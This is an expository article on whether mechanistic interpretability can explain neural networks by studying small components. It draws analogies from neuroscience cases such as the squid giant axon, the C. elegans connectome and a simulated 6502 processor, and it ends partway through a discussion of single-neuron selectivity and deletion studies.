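# Can small parts of neural networks be understood without studying full-scale systems?

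## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Programmers write the procedure that trains a network, but that procedure sets the numbers that govern what the network does, and nobody knows in advance what method those numbers will amount to. Researchers try to work out the method from the finished network. Many networks are too big for anyone to go through number by number. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of these numbers. Researchers therefore do much of their work on a small scale, studying a few neurons in a large network or training a miniature network on one task, and hope to learn something about the systems people use.

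Some researchers defend studying small parts of neural networks as more than a convenience. They argue that these parts are the right place to start, as cells were for biology, and that much the same parts appear in many networks.

### The parts of a network

An artificial neuron is a short calculation. It takes several numbers as input, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds one more number called the bias. In many networks a function called ReLU (for rectified linear unit) then turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total as it is. In symbols, with inputs x, weights w and bias b:

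activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 3 and 1, weights 2 and −4 and a bias of −1, the total is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the neuron's activation is 1. If the second input rises to 2, the total falls to −3 and the activation is 0.

A layer is a set of neurons that take their input from the previous layer and pass their activations to the next. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and training changes them in small steps to improve the outputs. Most large language models also contain attention heads. These models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head divides a total of one into shares among that token and the tokens before it, then brings in information from each in proportion to its share. Some heads give nearly all of the total to the previous token.

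A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curved edge in a picture. It is usually a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons, such as 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another. The simplest case is a single neuron. The definition is not fully settled. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah objects that defining a feature as "a property people can name" leaves out any feature that humans do not understand. He leans towards defining features as the independent units that a network's activations break down into.

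A circuit is a set of components and the weights joining them that together carry out one computation. A component is any part of a trained network, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a whole circuit. Researchers most often test what a component does by ablation, which means removing it or overwriting its activation with another value, then running the network again to see how the output changes.

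### Three meanings of "small"

Studying networks "in the small" can mean three different things. Researchers may examine a component inside a large network while the rest of the network runs on ordinary inputs, as in ablation. They may examine a component outside its network, by copying out the weights of one circuit and working out what it would do alone. Or they may study a complete, trained network that has few parameters. A toy model is a small network built or trained to show one phenomenon in a simplified setting. A full-scale system is a network with the size and training of those that companies put into products, today usually a large language model.

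The difference matters because each kind of study needs its own justification. An ablation inside a large network establishes a fact about that network, at least for the inputs the researcher tried. Analyzing a circuit on paper does so only if the rest of the network would not change what the circuit does. Findings from a small network apply to a large one only if the two share a mechanism. The advantage of small networks is that a person can understand them completely. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can understand a large network by trying its inputs one by one. Olah lists toy networks with few input dimensions as one way to avoid this problem, but he prefers to read the parameters, as a programmer might recover the logic of a compiled program from its machine code.

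### "Zoom In" and the microscope

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group then at OpenAI, makes the fullest case for studying small parts. Most interpretability work at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. The essay proposes instead to treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. It compares this approach to microscopy, which revealed cells and so made possible a kind of biology that went beyond careful zoology. According to the essay, the microscope was neglected for some fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through it, and those drawings were qualitative.

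Olah and colleagues model the essay's three claims on three that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study just as rigorously. The third, which the essay calls universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Schwann's third claim, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues point this out and call their own claims speculative.

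Their best example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron responds to curved edges at one orientation. Several kinds of evidence supported this. Images optimised by computer to excite these neurons showed curves, as did the photographs that excited them most. When the researchers rotated a picture, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. The weights feeding each neuron formed a curve. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of such a detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the handmade version behaved much like the original.

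The strongest form of the argument generalizes from cases like this. Claims about a whole network are hard to state precisely and harder to test, but a claim about a small circuit is testable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing a weight. If the circuit is small enough, the claim becomes mathematical. With enough effort, researchers could break statements about the whole network down into statements about circuits. If the same circuits form everywhere, findings about one network would also apply to others. The essay suggests that the result could be something like a periodic table of visual features.

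The evidence for these steps is uneven, though it is good for the curve detectors. The essay describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal: the curve detectors and one other simple feature had turned up in four vision networks. It offers only a hope that whole networks can be broken down into circuits, and it describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things as a major obstacle.

The comparison with cells is weakest where the argument relies on it most, in assuming that the parts have clear boundaries. A cell has a membrane that can be seen under a microscope. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, also describes the aim as taking a network apart and studying the parts in isolation, but it concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers. Designers chose those units,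 and the units that training produces may not line up with them, so researchers have to find the boundaries of the trained units before they can study them.

### Separability, transfer and composition

The argument needs three assumptions, and a result can satisfy two of them but fail the third. The first, separability, is that a part does the same thing in isolation as in the whole network. The second, transfer, is that findings from a small network also hold in a large one. The third, composition, is that knowing the parts and their connections is enough to explain the behaviour of the whole.

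Separability can fail even if transfer and composition hold. For example, one attention head might push a language model towards a certain next word while another pushes it away by almost the same amount. A researcher who studied either head by itself would overestimate its importance, because together the two have almost no effect. Yet the same pair might form in both small and large networks, and anyone who knew both heads and how their effects add up could predict the output. Real models seem to be more complicated. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026), a preprint on circuits in large language models, reports that in one common type of model, the heads that contribute most to a task change between easy and hard versions of the input. A head's role in these models therefore depends on what the rest of the network is processing.

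Findings from a small network may not transfer to a large one, even when both can be fully broken down into parts we understand. A small network might tell French from English by the accented letters and a large one by the grammar, each with a simple circuit that fully explains its answers. The small network's circuit would then not explain how the large one distinguishes the languages. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly complains that most circuit explanations fit one fixed task and one model, and that it is unclear how conclusions from toy models extend to language models with ordinary training.

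A finding can carry over from one model to another in some respects and not in others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five respects in which components of two models might match: their function, their position in the network, when they appear in training, their relations to other components, and the region of weight-space they occupy. Trott tested some of these on heads that attend to the preceding token. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs of each size that differed in their random starting values. For each head he averaged the share of attention that each token gave to the one before it. In all four sizes, heads with a high average appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text, though larger models developed them earlier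 and more strongly. Their position in the network varied much more than their timing. Even the largest of these models is far smaller than a full-scale system, and Trott notes that a pattern of attention does not yet establish what a head is for.

A network's design may matter more than its size. Many researchers expect larger models to spread each computation over more components and to hold more redundant copies, so that removing one head changes little. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares multi-head attention, in which every head has its own full set of weights, with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights. On the three tasks tested, a small sample, circuits in the grouped-query models concentrated in one or two heads, while those in the multi-head models spread over tens to hundreds. If the result holds up, size alone need not make the method fail, but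 a small network of one design may be a poor guide to a large one of another. Much of the earlier work did not control for design.

The assumption people most easily take for granted is composition, that understanding the parts of a network is enough to understand the whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that researchers with access to a network have all its weights, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene at any point as precisely as they like. They know all the arithmetic and still do not understand the system. The same difficulty may arise even if circuits are better parts to study than individual multiplications. Researchers might understand each of thousands of circuits, and recognize each from other networks, but be unable to work out their joint effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare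 this to the open question of whether the laws of heat follow from those of particle physics. They add that a product usually wraps a language model in other software, which may sample its outputs, give it tools or run several copies together, so an explanation of the model alone may not cover what the larger system does.

### When a system comes apart

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon addressed the general problem in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), decades before large neural networks existed. He describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a non-simple way. Someone may believe that the parts determine everything about such a system, he writes, and still be a "pragmatic holist", because inferring the whole from the parts is not trivial. The inference becomes manageable if the system is nearly decomposable, meaning that it consists of blocks with strong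 interactions inside each block and weak ones between blocks. Each block then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one can ignore the detail inside them.

Simon's example is heat in a well-insulated building, and a version with two rooms shows the effect of the weak links. Each room has two cubicles with a thin partition between them, and each cubicle also touches one cubicle of the other room through a thicker wall. Heat flows through the partitions at rate 1 and through the thicker wall at rate ε (epsilon), per hour and per degree of difference. For the first cubicle of room A, which touches the first cubicle of room B:

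dA₁/dt = −(A₁ − A₂) − ε(A₁ − B₁)

The other three cubicles follow the same pattern. Say that room A starts with cubicles at 40 and 20 degrees, an average of 30, and both cubicles of room B start at 10. Adding and subtracting the equations shows that the gap between the two cubicles of room A shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2t), which halves it about every 21 minutes. The gap between the averages of the two rooms shrinks as e^(−2εt). Somebody who studied room A alone would forecast an average of 30 degrees for ever. After two hours the forecast fares like this:

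| ε (link between rooms) | Time for the gap between rooms to halve | True average of room A after 2 hours | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 35 hours | 29.6° | 0.4° |
| 0.1 | 3.5 hours | 26.7° | 3.3° |
| 0.5 | 42 minutes | 21.4° | 8.6° |
| 1 | 21 minutes | 20.2° | 9.8° |

When ε is 0.01, studying one room alone gives nearly correct results for hours, and correcting them requires only the average temperature of room B. As ε grows, the error grows and the two time scales become less distinct. At ε = 1, the thicker wall conducts heat as well as the partitions do, so the division into rooms is arbitrary, and it would be just as reasonable to pair each cubicle with its neighbour across the wall.

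In a neural network the blocks would be circuits and the links would be the weights between them, but two features of networks make the condition harder to meet than the table suggests. First, a neuron may take input from thousands of others, and a thousand links of 0.01 can add up to 10. Second, ReLU makes the influences interact. Suppose a neuron gets 1.5 from its own block and also takes input from a neuron in another block through a weight of −0.01. If that other neuron has an activation of 200, it subtracts 2 from the receiving neuron's total, which falls to −0.5. The receiving neuron's activation is then 0, and small changes inside its own block have no effect on it. The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises this objection to Simon's theory in general, arguing that where causes combine non-linearly, it becomes doubtful whether anyone can disentangle the influences of connected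 subsystems.

Simon expected nearly decomposable systems in nature because things that evolve step by step should tend to consist of blocks. He illustrated this with a parable of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts, only one of whom uses stable subassemblies of ten. If there is a one per cent chance of an interruption each time a part is added, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces when its maker puts it down, the watchmaker without subassemblies needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This reasoning may not extend to trained networks, because training usually adjusts all the parameters together, a little at each step, and nothing falls apart in between. Simon also allowed that complex systems without such blocks might exist and largely escape human observation and understanding. If so, the tidy circuits that researchers have found so far could be the ones that are easy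 to find rather than a representative sample.

Olah would resist making separate blocks the test. He thinks blocks help, but that understanding a network depends on its activations breaking down into features with a coherent meaning. He compares a network without separate blocks to a program written as one giant function, which is unpleasant to read but readable as long as its variables mean something. On this view, near-decomposability is sufficient for understanding a network but not necessary. The view still requires independence, though of features rather than blocks of components, so one has to show that each feature means the same thing whatever the others are doing.

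### From the parts back to the whole

Even when a system can be separated cleanly into parts, researchers still have to work out how the parts fit together. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that a collection of partial explanations does not show how a trained system works as a whole. They criticize what they call the divide-and-conquer strategy in the wider field of explainable AI, in which researchers develop separate explanation methods for separate situations. One such method marks which parts of an image influenced a single decision. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. People could fool it by sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple. Marking the label as important to the answer does not explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the apple. Researchers found the explanation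 by studying the inside of the network, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

Kästner and Crook recommend taking a network apart, as the life sciences do with their subjects, provided that researchers also work out which part carries out which function and how the parts are organised, and then rebuild the mechanism to test whether it works. Their chief example is the handmade curve detector from "Zoom In". It is a fair one, since a wrong account of the circuit would probably have produced a detector that failed. But the detector is only one circuit in the early layers of a vision network, InceptionV1, and nobody had rebuilt the whole network that way, so the example supports separability much better than it supports composition. Kästner and Crook answer the objection that neural networks can't be decomposed by arguing that decomposability is a matter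 of degree, and that only serious attempts can settle how decomposable a given network is.

Kästner and Crook concede that such work takes more money, labour and technical skill than ready-made explanation methods do, but part of their defence is that insights into one language model may well transfer to others. Whether they transfer also affects who can contribute. Trott ran all his models on a 2022 Mac laptop. If findings like his carry over, a student without a budget can discover things that are true of commercial systems. If they do not, somebody has to repeat the work on the large models, and when a company keeps its parameters private, only its staff and the outsiders it admits can do this. Olah and colleagues also allow that some lessons may transfer while researchers must learn others from scratch. A laptop study would then still be worth doing, but the researcher would need a partner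 with a bigger computer and access to the large model's parameters.

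## What nerve cells and small nervous systems show

Neuroscientists were studying single cells and small circuits long before anyone trained a large artificial network. Olah and colleagues drew their microscope comparison from cell biology in general, but the nervous system is a closer match to an artificial network because it also consists of many units that pass signals to one another. Neuroscience has had one great success from starting small, but in several cases researchers knew a lot about the parts and still predicted the whole badly.

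### The squid giant axon

A nerve cell sends signals along a fibre called the axon. Each signal is a brief swing in the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, called an action potential or spike, which travels along the fibre. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two physiologists at Cambridge, worked on the giant axon of the squid, which can be half a millimetre thick, wide enough to hold a long electrode. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, explained the spike with an equation for the current through a small area of membrane:

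I = C · dV/dt + gK · n⁴ · (V − VK) + gNa · m³ · h · (V − VNa) + gL · (V − VL)

Here I is the total current through one square centimetre of membrane, and V is the distance of the voltage from its resting value. The first term is the current needed to change the voltage, since the membrane stores charge as a capacitor does. C is the charge it stores per unit of voltage. The other three terms are the currents carried through the membrane by potassium, by sodium, and by a small leak of chloride and other ions, in that order. Each is a conductance, which measures how easily the ions get through, times a driving force. For potassium, the driving force is the difference between V and VK, the voltage at which potassium would have no net flow.

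The constants gK and gNa are the highest conductances the membrane can reach for potassium and sodium. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of that maximum is in use at any moment. All three follow equations of the same form, which for n is:

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

The rates α and β depend only on the voltage at that moment. In Hodgkin and Huxley's physical picture, potassium can cross the membrane only where four particles have all moved into position. Here n is the fraction of particles in position, and α and β are the rates at which particles arrive and leave. The fourth power makes the conductance very sensitive to n. In one axon, n was about 0.315 at rest and settled at 0.961 after the voltage jumped by 109 millivolts. So n roughly tripled, while n⁴ rose from 0.01 to 0.85 and the potassium conductance increased 86-fold.

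A spike occurs because these variables change at different speeds. When something raises the voltage far enough, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and lets in more sodium. h and n change more slowly. As h falls, it shuts off the sodium current, and as n rises, it lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back down.

Hodgkin and Huxley got the numbers in these equations from voltage-clamp experiments, not from spikes. In a voltage clamp, electronics hold the voltage at a chosen value while the experimenter records the current. With the voltage fixed, dV/dt is zero and the first term disappears, so only the ionic currents remain. To help separate the sodium current from the potassium current, they replaced the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline, another positive ion. They fitted their equations to these records and then, without adjusting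 anything, calculated what a membrane would do with the clamp off.

The calculated spikes had nearly the right height, shape and duration. The model also had a threshold, at about 6 millivolts against about 8 in the experiment, and a period after each spike in which a second shock had little effect. To get the speed of a travelling spike, Hodgkin and Huxley combined the membrane equation with the equation for current flowing along a cable, guessed a speed and calculated the result by hand. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, so they could close in on the right value. They got 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the real axon.

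This is a strong demonstration of composition, as defined in the previous section. A patch of membrane held at a fixed voltage does not spike, and nothing travels along it, yet its measured properties were enough to predict a travelling spike to within about 11 per cent. Separability held less well. Hodgkin and Huxley believed that an axon has a considerably lower resting potential outside the animal than inside it, and that restoring the potential would change several details, for example by removing the small oscillations that follow a spike.

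They also cautioned that equations of a very different form would probably have fitted as well, and that the good predictions were no evidence for the four particles. The historical review *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that the 1952 papers describe the membrane purely mathematically and never mention ion channels, the structures later found to let the ions through. Similarly, an interpretability researcher's account of a circuit may predict its output correctly even if the network computes that output in a different way.

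### Why one squid cell was enough

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that many kinds of excitable cell share a common mechanism, because changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on them. But spikes in different tissues have such different shapes that at least some of the numbers in the equations had to be very different. Later work supported both points. CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952*, an entry in an online library of biological models, describes the form of their equations as the basis for almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle. But modellers had to find new values for each tissue, and for some cells they had to add terms, such as one for calcium.

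The form carried over because ion channels are proteins, and animals as different as squid and humans inherit related genes for them from common ancestors. Anyone who had known this in 1952 could have predicted that the result would transfer, and roughly how far. Without such a reason to generalize from one squid cell, physiologists would have had to check every other animal separately.

### A worm with a complete wiring diagram

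The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has a nervous system of 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a diagram of the connections between them, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. If knowing an animal's neurons and their connections were enough to explain it, this worm should be the easiest animal to explain.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the worm's wiring predicts the signalling between its neurons. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. In the heads of 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 per cent of the possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, 1,310 of these pairs had a functional connection,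 meaning that stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, either directly or through other neurons.

For comparison, they simulated the same experiment, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses (the contact points between neurons) and its sign, excitatory or inhibitory, from gene expression. Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more strongly in the worm. Across all pairs, however, the fit was so poor that R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, meaning that always guessing the average response would have been more accurate. Many pairs with a direct connection in the diagram passed a strict test for having no functional connection, and some pairs that should barely have influenced each other had large responses.

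One possible explanation is that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to their own measurements, allowing only connections that appear in the diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. A second explanation is that neurons also signal in ways that no wiring diagram shows. They can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a matching receptor. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the wiring predicted the signalling somewhat better. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it strongly activated three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seemed to communicate only through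 this kind of release.

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on anatomy, gene expression and receptor chemistry into a draft map of the wireless neuropeptide links that the 1986 diagram leaves out. The map shows a dense network with hubs that few people had studied.

The disagreement between wiring and signalling may have other causes. The engineered worms moved much more slowly than ordinary ones even before the team immobilised them for recording, so their signalling may have been unusual. The simulation's assumptions about time scales could also be wrong. But some discrepancies, such as RID's effects, don't depend on the simulation, and the map Randi and colleagues measured predicted the spontaneous activity of other worms better than the anatomy did.

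This is only weak evidence against composition, because nobody had a full list of parts and links. The diagram doesn't give the strengths or signs of connections, and it omits a whole class of connection. Anatomy alone did not supply the full list, as researchers had hoped it would, but researchers who study an artificial network do have one.

### Many settings, one rhythm

Even if researchers knew the strength of every synapse and every property of every cell, they would face another problem, because circuits with different values can produce nearly the same activity. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder demonstrated this in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), using a three-cell model of a small circuit that produces a steady rhythm for the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. They simulated more than 20 million versions of the model, each with a different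 combination of cell properties and synapse strengths, and found that widely different combinations gave practically indistinguishable rhythms.

Suppose a rhythm depends on the product of the strengths of two connections. An animal with strengths 2 and 6 would have the same rhythm as one with strengths 6 and 2, because both products are 12. Somebody who studied only the first animal would conclude that the second connection must be the stronger one, which is false of the other animal. Averaging the two animals would give strengths of 4 and 4, whose product is 16. That describes a circuit that neither animal has and that produces the wrong rhythm.

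For artificial networks, the result is mainly evidence against transfer, because two networks that behave identically may have different internal settings, and a circuit found in one need not exist in the other. Coarser findings could still transfer, since the same three cells fired in the same order in all the successful models. The discovery also required a small model, because nobody could have run 20 million versions of a large one.

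### A chip with known workings

The cases so far had no known right answer to check results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, instead applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, reproducing all 3,510 of its switching transistors. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

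To imitate brain lesions, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while 200 others each stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest made no difference. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might mistakenly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

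The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program can use, so none of them is specific to one game. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games to use a certain instruction before its first frame. Every transistor needed only for that instruction will then look like a Donkey Kong transistor, until someone tries a fourth game that uses the same instruction. Each deletion correctly showed that the processor needed that transistor for that game, but it would be a mistake to infer the transistor's purpose from the few tasks that the experimenter happened to try.

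Other standard methods gave a similar mixture of true and misleading results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with screen brightness | Some transistors with a strong preference for certain levels | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
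| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers (which hold values in use) | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that track the clock and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

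Jonas and Kording did not conclude that the methods are worthless. They argue that deletions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation, and that anyone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for them.

The blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist, objects that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. Engineers design computers in separate layers so that transistor makers need not think about video games, or game programmers about transistors. A transistor's activity is therefore unlikely to match anything in a game. Evolution, development and learning have no such layers, and they gradually adjust the parts of a brain according to how the whole animal fares. On this view, that is why neuroscientists have found cells that respond to one particular actress, and why interpretability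 researchers find meaningful units in trained networks. The post offers this as a guess and admits that finding such units is well short of a full mechanical explanation.

The objection answers the brightness result well, because training is a reason to expect a network's units to match things in the world. It answers the deletion results less well. Some transistors falsely appeared specific to Donkey Kong because transistors serve many purposes and the experiment covered only a few tasks. Both conditions can also hold in studies of trained networks. For example, an attention head that brings in information from the previous token could be useful for thousands of tasks. If an experimenter tests three and the head matters for only one, it will look specific to that task.

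### Feathers and flight

The vision scientist David Marr thought it was often a mistake to start from the parts. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites his remark that someone interested in how birds fly should start with aerodynamics, not the materials of feathers. Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. For a cash register, the top level is what it does, which is addition. The middle level is the method, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when the sum passes nine, and the bottom level is the machinery, which might be gears or silicon. The paper calls for interpretability researchers to work at all three levels and describes the top one as relatively neglected.

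Hodgkin and Huxley's work is evidence against a strict reading of Marr's advice, since they started with the material and explained the spike. But they already knew what a spike was and had recordings of many, so they knew what their equations had to produce. Jonas and Kording's remark about adders supports the same point. Marr's advice is also harder to follow for a language model than for a bird. The training task, predicting the next token, is easy to state, but knowing the task reveals very little about how to do it, and there is no established theory of writing or reasoning to guide the study of language models as aerodynamics guides the study of flight.

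Two 2024 models of the fruit fly's brain suggest how much a little knowledge of what the larger system does can add to a wiring diagram. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the measured connections of 64 types of cell in the fly's motion pathways. They did not know the properties of the individual cells or synapses, so they estimated them by training the network to detect motion. The model cells' activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the whole fly brain using only the measured wiring, the type of chemical signal each neuron sends, and the same simple firing rule for every neuron. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it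 correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that the fly needs to start feeding.

Wiring predicted more in the fly than in the worm partly because the tests differed. The fly models had to predict which cells take part in a particular task, while Randi and colleagues compared response strengths for every pair of worm neurons they could measure. Size may also matter, since Randi and colleagues suggest that signalling by drifting neuropeptides may suit a very small animal particularly well, and that distance might make it slower or weaker in larger brains. Lappalainen's model was also constrained by its task. Wiring leaves many settings open, as the stomach circuit shows, but requiring the network to detect motion rules out most of them, so a little information about a circuit's purpose can make up for a lot of missing detail about its parts.

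### The case for toy models in neuroscience

Some neuroscientists think their field should use much smaller models than these. *Not playing around*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, argues that models with a handful of neurons remain essential and may even be all that neuroscience needs. Its main argument is that a model should suit its task. Many experiments reduce behaviour to a choice between two levers or a button press after a flash, and networks of one to four neurons can solve many of these tasks. Researchers have nevertheless used Centaur, a language model with more than 70 billion parameters, to model people doing them. Centaur has about ten million times as many parameters as the worm's nervous system has connections, and about a thousand times as many as the fruit fly's, although both animals make decisions and learn from rewards.

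This shows that a tiny network is enough for the task, but an animal may do the task differently, since the stomach circuit can produce the same behaviour with very different settings. An animal that also has to find food and avoid predators may well make a simple choice with circuits it uses for other things.

The essay also argues, more persuasively, that toy models are a good place to test methods because one can check the answer. Deleting one component at a time can give a wrong account of a network with a single hidden neuron, and it is hard to see why adding neurons would fix such a method. Jonas and Kording recommend their chip for testing methods too. But these tests are much better for ruling methods out than for approving them, because a method that works on three neurons may still fail on three billion, for instance if there are too many combinations to try. The Transmitter essay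 acknowledges that some phenomena appear only at scale, such as the progression from edges to shapes to objects across the layers of deep vision networks, and that toy models are likely to struggle with the more natural tasks that neuroscientists increasingly study.

### What AI researchers already have

The squid axon is the most encouraging of these cases, but it is a poor precedent for interpretability. Hodgkin and Huxley used voltage-clamp experiments to discover the law that governs the basic unit of the nervous system. AI researchers wrote the equivalent law for artificial networks, so they have known it exactly from the start.

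The squid work doesn't help researchers find the role each neuron has learned, because the membrane equation would be the same whether a spike meant "flee" or "food". Finding out what a neuron is for is closer to what Jonas and Kording attempted with the chip, where every transistor followed a known rule and the hard part was working out what each one was for.

Artificial networks also lack the shared ancestry that explains why findings transfer between animals. Ion channels are alike in squid and humans because both inherited them. Two artificial networks that start from different random numbers inherit no learned roles from each other, so each has to develop its own. They may still develop similar parts because they have similar designs and learn from similar data, much as distantly related animals have evolved similar eyes. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it predicts similarity only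 where the data and the design leave few good alternatives, and researchers have to check it for each kind of component.

In other respects AI researchers are far better off. Neuroscientists have to infer a connection's strength from the number of synapses or from indirect measurements, while anyone with access to an artificial network can read every weight. Living cells also change while people study them. One of the axons that Hodgkin and Huxley compared with their model had been stored for five hours, and others differed in how strongly they oscillated. In the worm, the same pair of neurons could respond on one trial and not on the next, and even the sign of the response could change. Researchers can repeat an experiment exactly on a trained network with fixed weights by giving it the same input and the same random numbers. They can also copy the network, damage the copy and go back to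 the original.

Jonas and Kording had complete access to their simulated chip, and the standard methods still misled them. But complete access does make mistakes easier to find. A surgeon cannot give the same patient a thousand different lesions and a thousand different tasks, but someone who suspects that a language model has a neuron for one particular task can test this by running thousands of other inputs through the model, with and without that neuron.

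## Single neurons studied one at a time

Neurons are the smallest components that researchers usually try to explain individually, so they are a natural place to test whether parts of a network can be understood separately. In ordinary networks, neurons often can't be understood this way, and some researchers have responded by training networks whose parts are easier to separate.

### Naming a neuron after what excites it

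To give a neuron a meaning, researchers often run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top twenty are all pictures of cats, they call it a cat neuron. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, mention sentiment neurons and parentheses neurons as other well-known examples, but add that most neurons have more puzzling patterns of activity. A common explanation for neurons that respond to a mixture of things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons (see the next section).

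A label of this kind describes only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 10 for each of twenty cat pictures and about 4 for each of ten thousand pictures of carpets, grass and fur coats. Its top twenty inputs suggest that it is a cat neuron, but the cat pictures account for only about half a per cent of its total activation.

The label also depends on which inputs the researcher used. In *An interpretability illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, changed with the dataset. For example, if a neuron responds to any list of names, the sentences that activate it most strongly would be team line-ups in a collection of sports reports and cast lists in a collection of film reviews. A researcher who had only one of these collections would find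 a plausible label and see no sign that it was wrong.

Even a correct label does not show whether the network uses the neuron. A neuron may respond only to cats but have almost no influence on the network's answer because its outgoing weights are close to zero. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* that a unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, in both artificial networks and brains, because of what later parts do with its signal. Olah and colleagues had more evidence for their curve detectors than top inputs alone provide, because they also read the weights and rebuilt the circuit by hand.

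### Are the clearest neurons the important ones?

A team at DeepMind tested whether neurons with an obvious meaning matter more than the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how strongly each unit prefers one class of picture, such as cats, over the others:

selectivity = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

Here μmax is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μrest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The score is 1 for a unit active only for cats and 0 for a unit equally active for all classes.

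They then deleted units one at a time, by fixing each one's activation at zero, and measured how much worse the network became at classifying pictures. They did this in three networks, from a small one that classifies handwritten digits to one with 50 layers that classifies photographs. In the two larger networks, a unit was a feature map, a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture.

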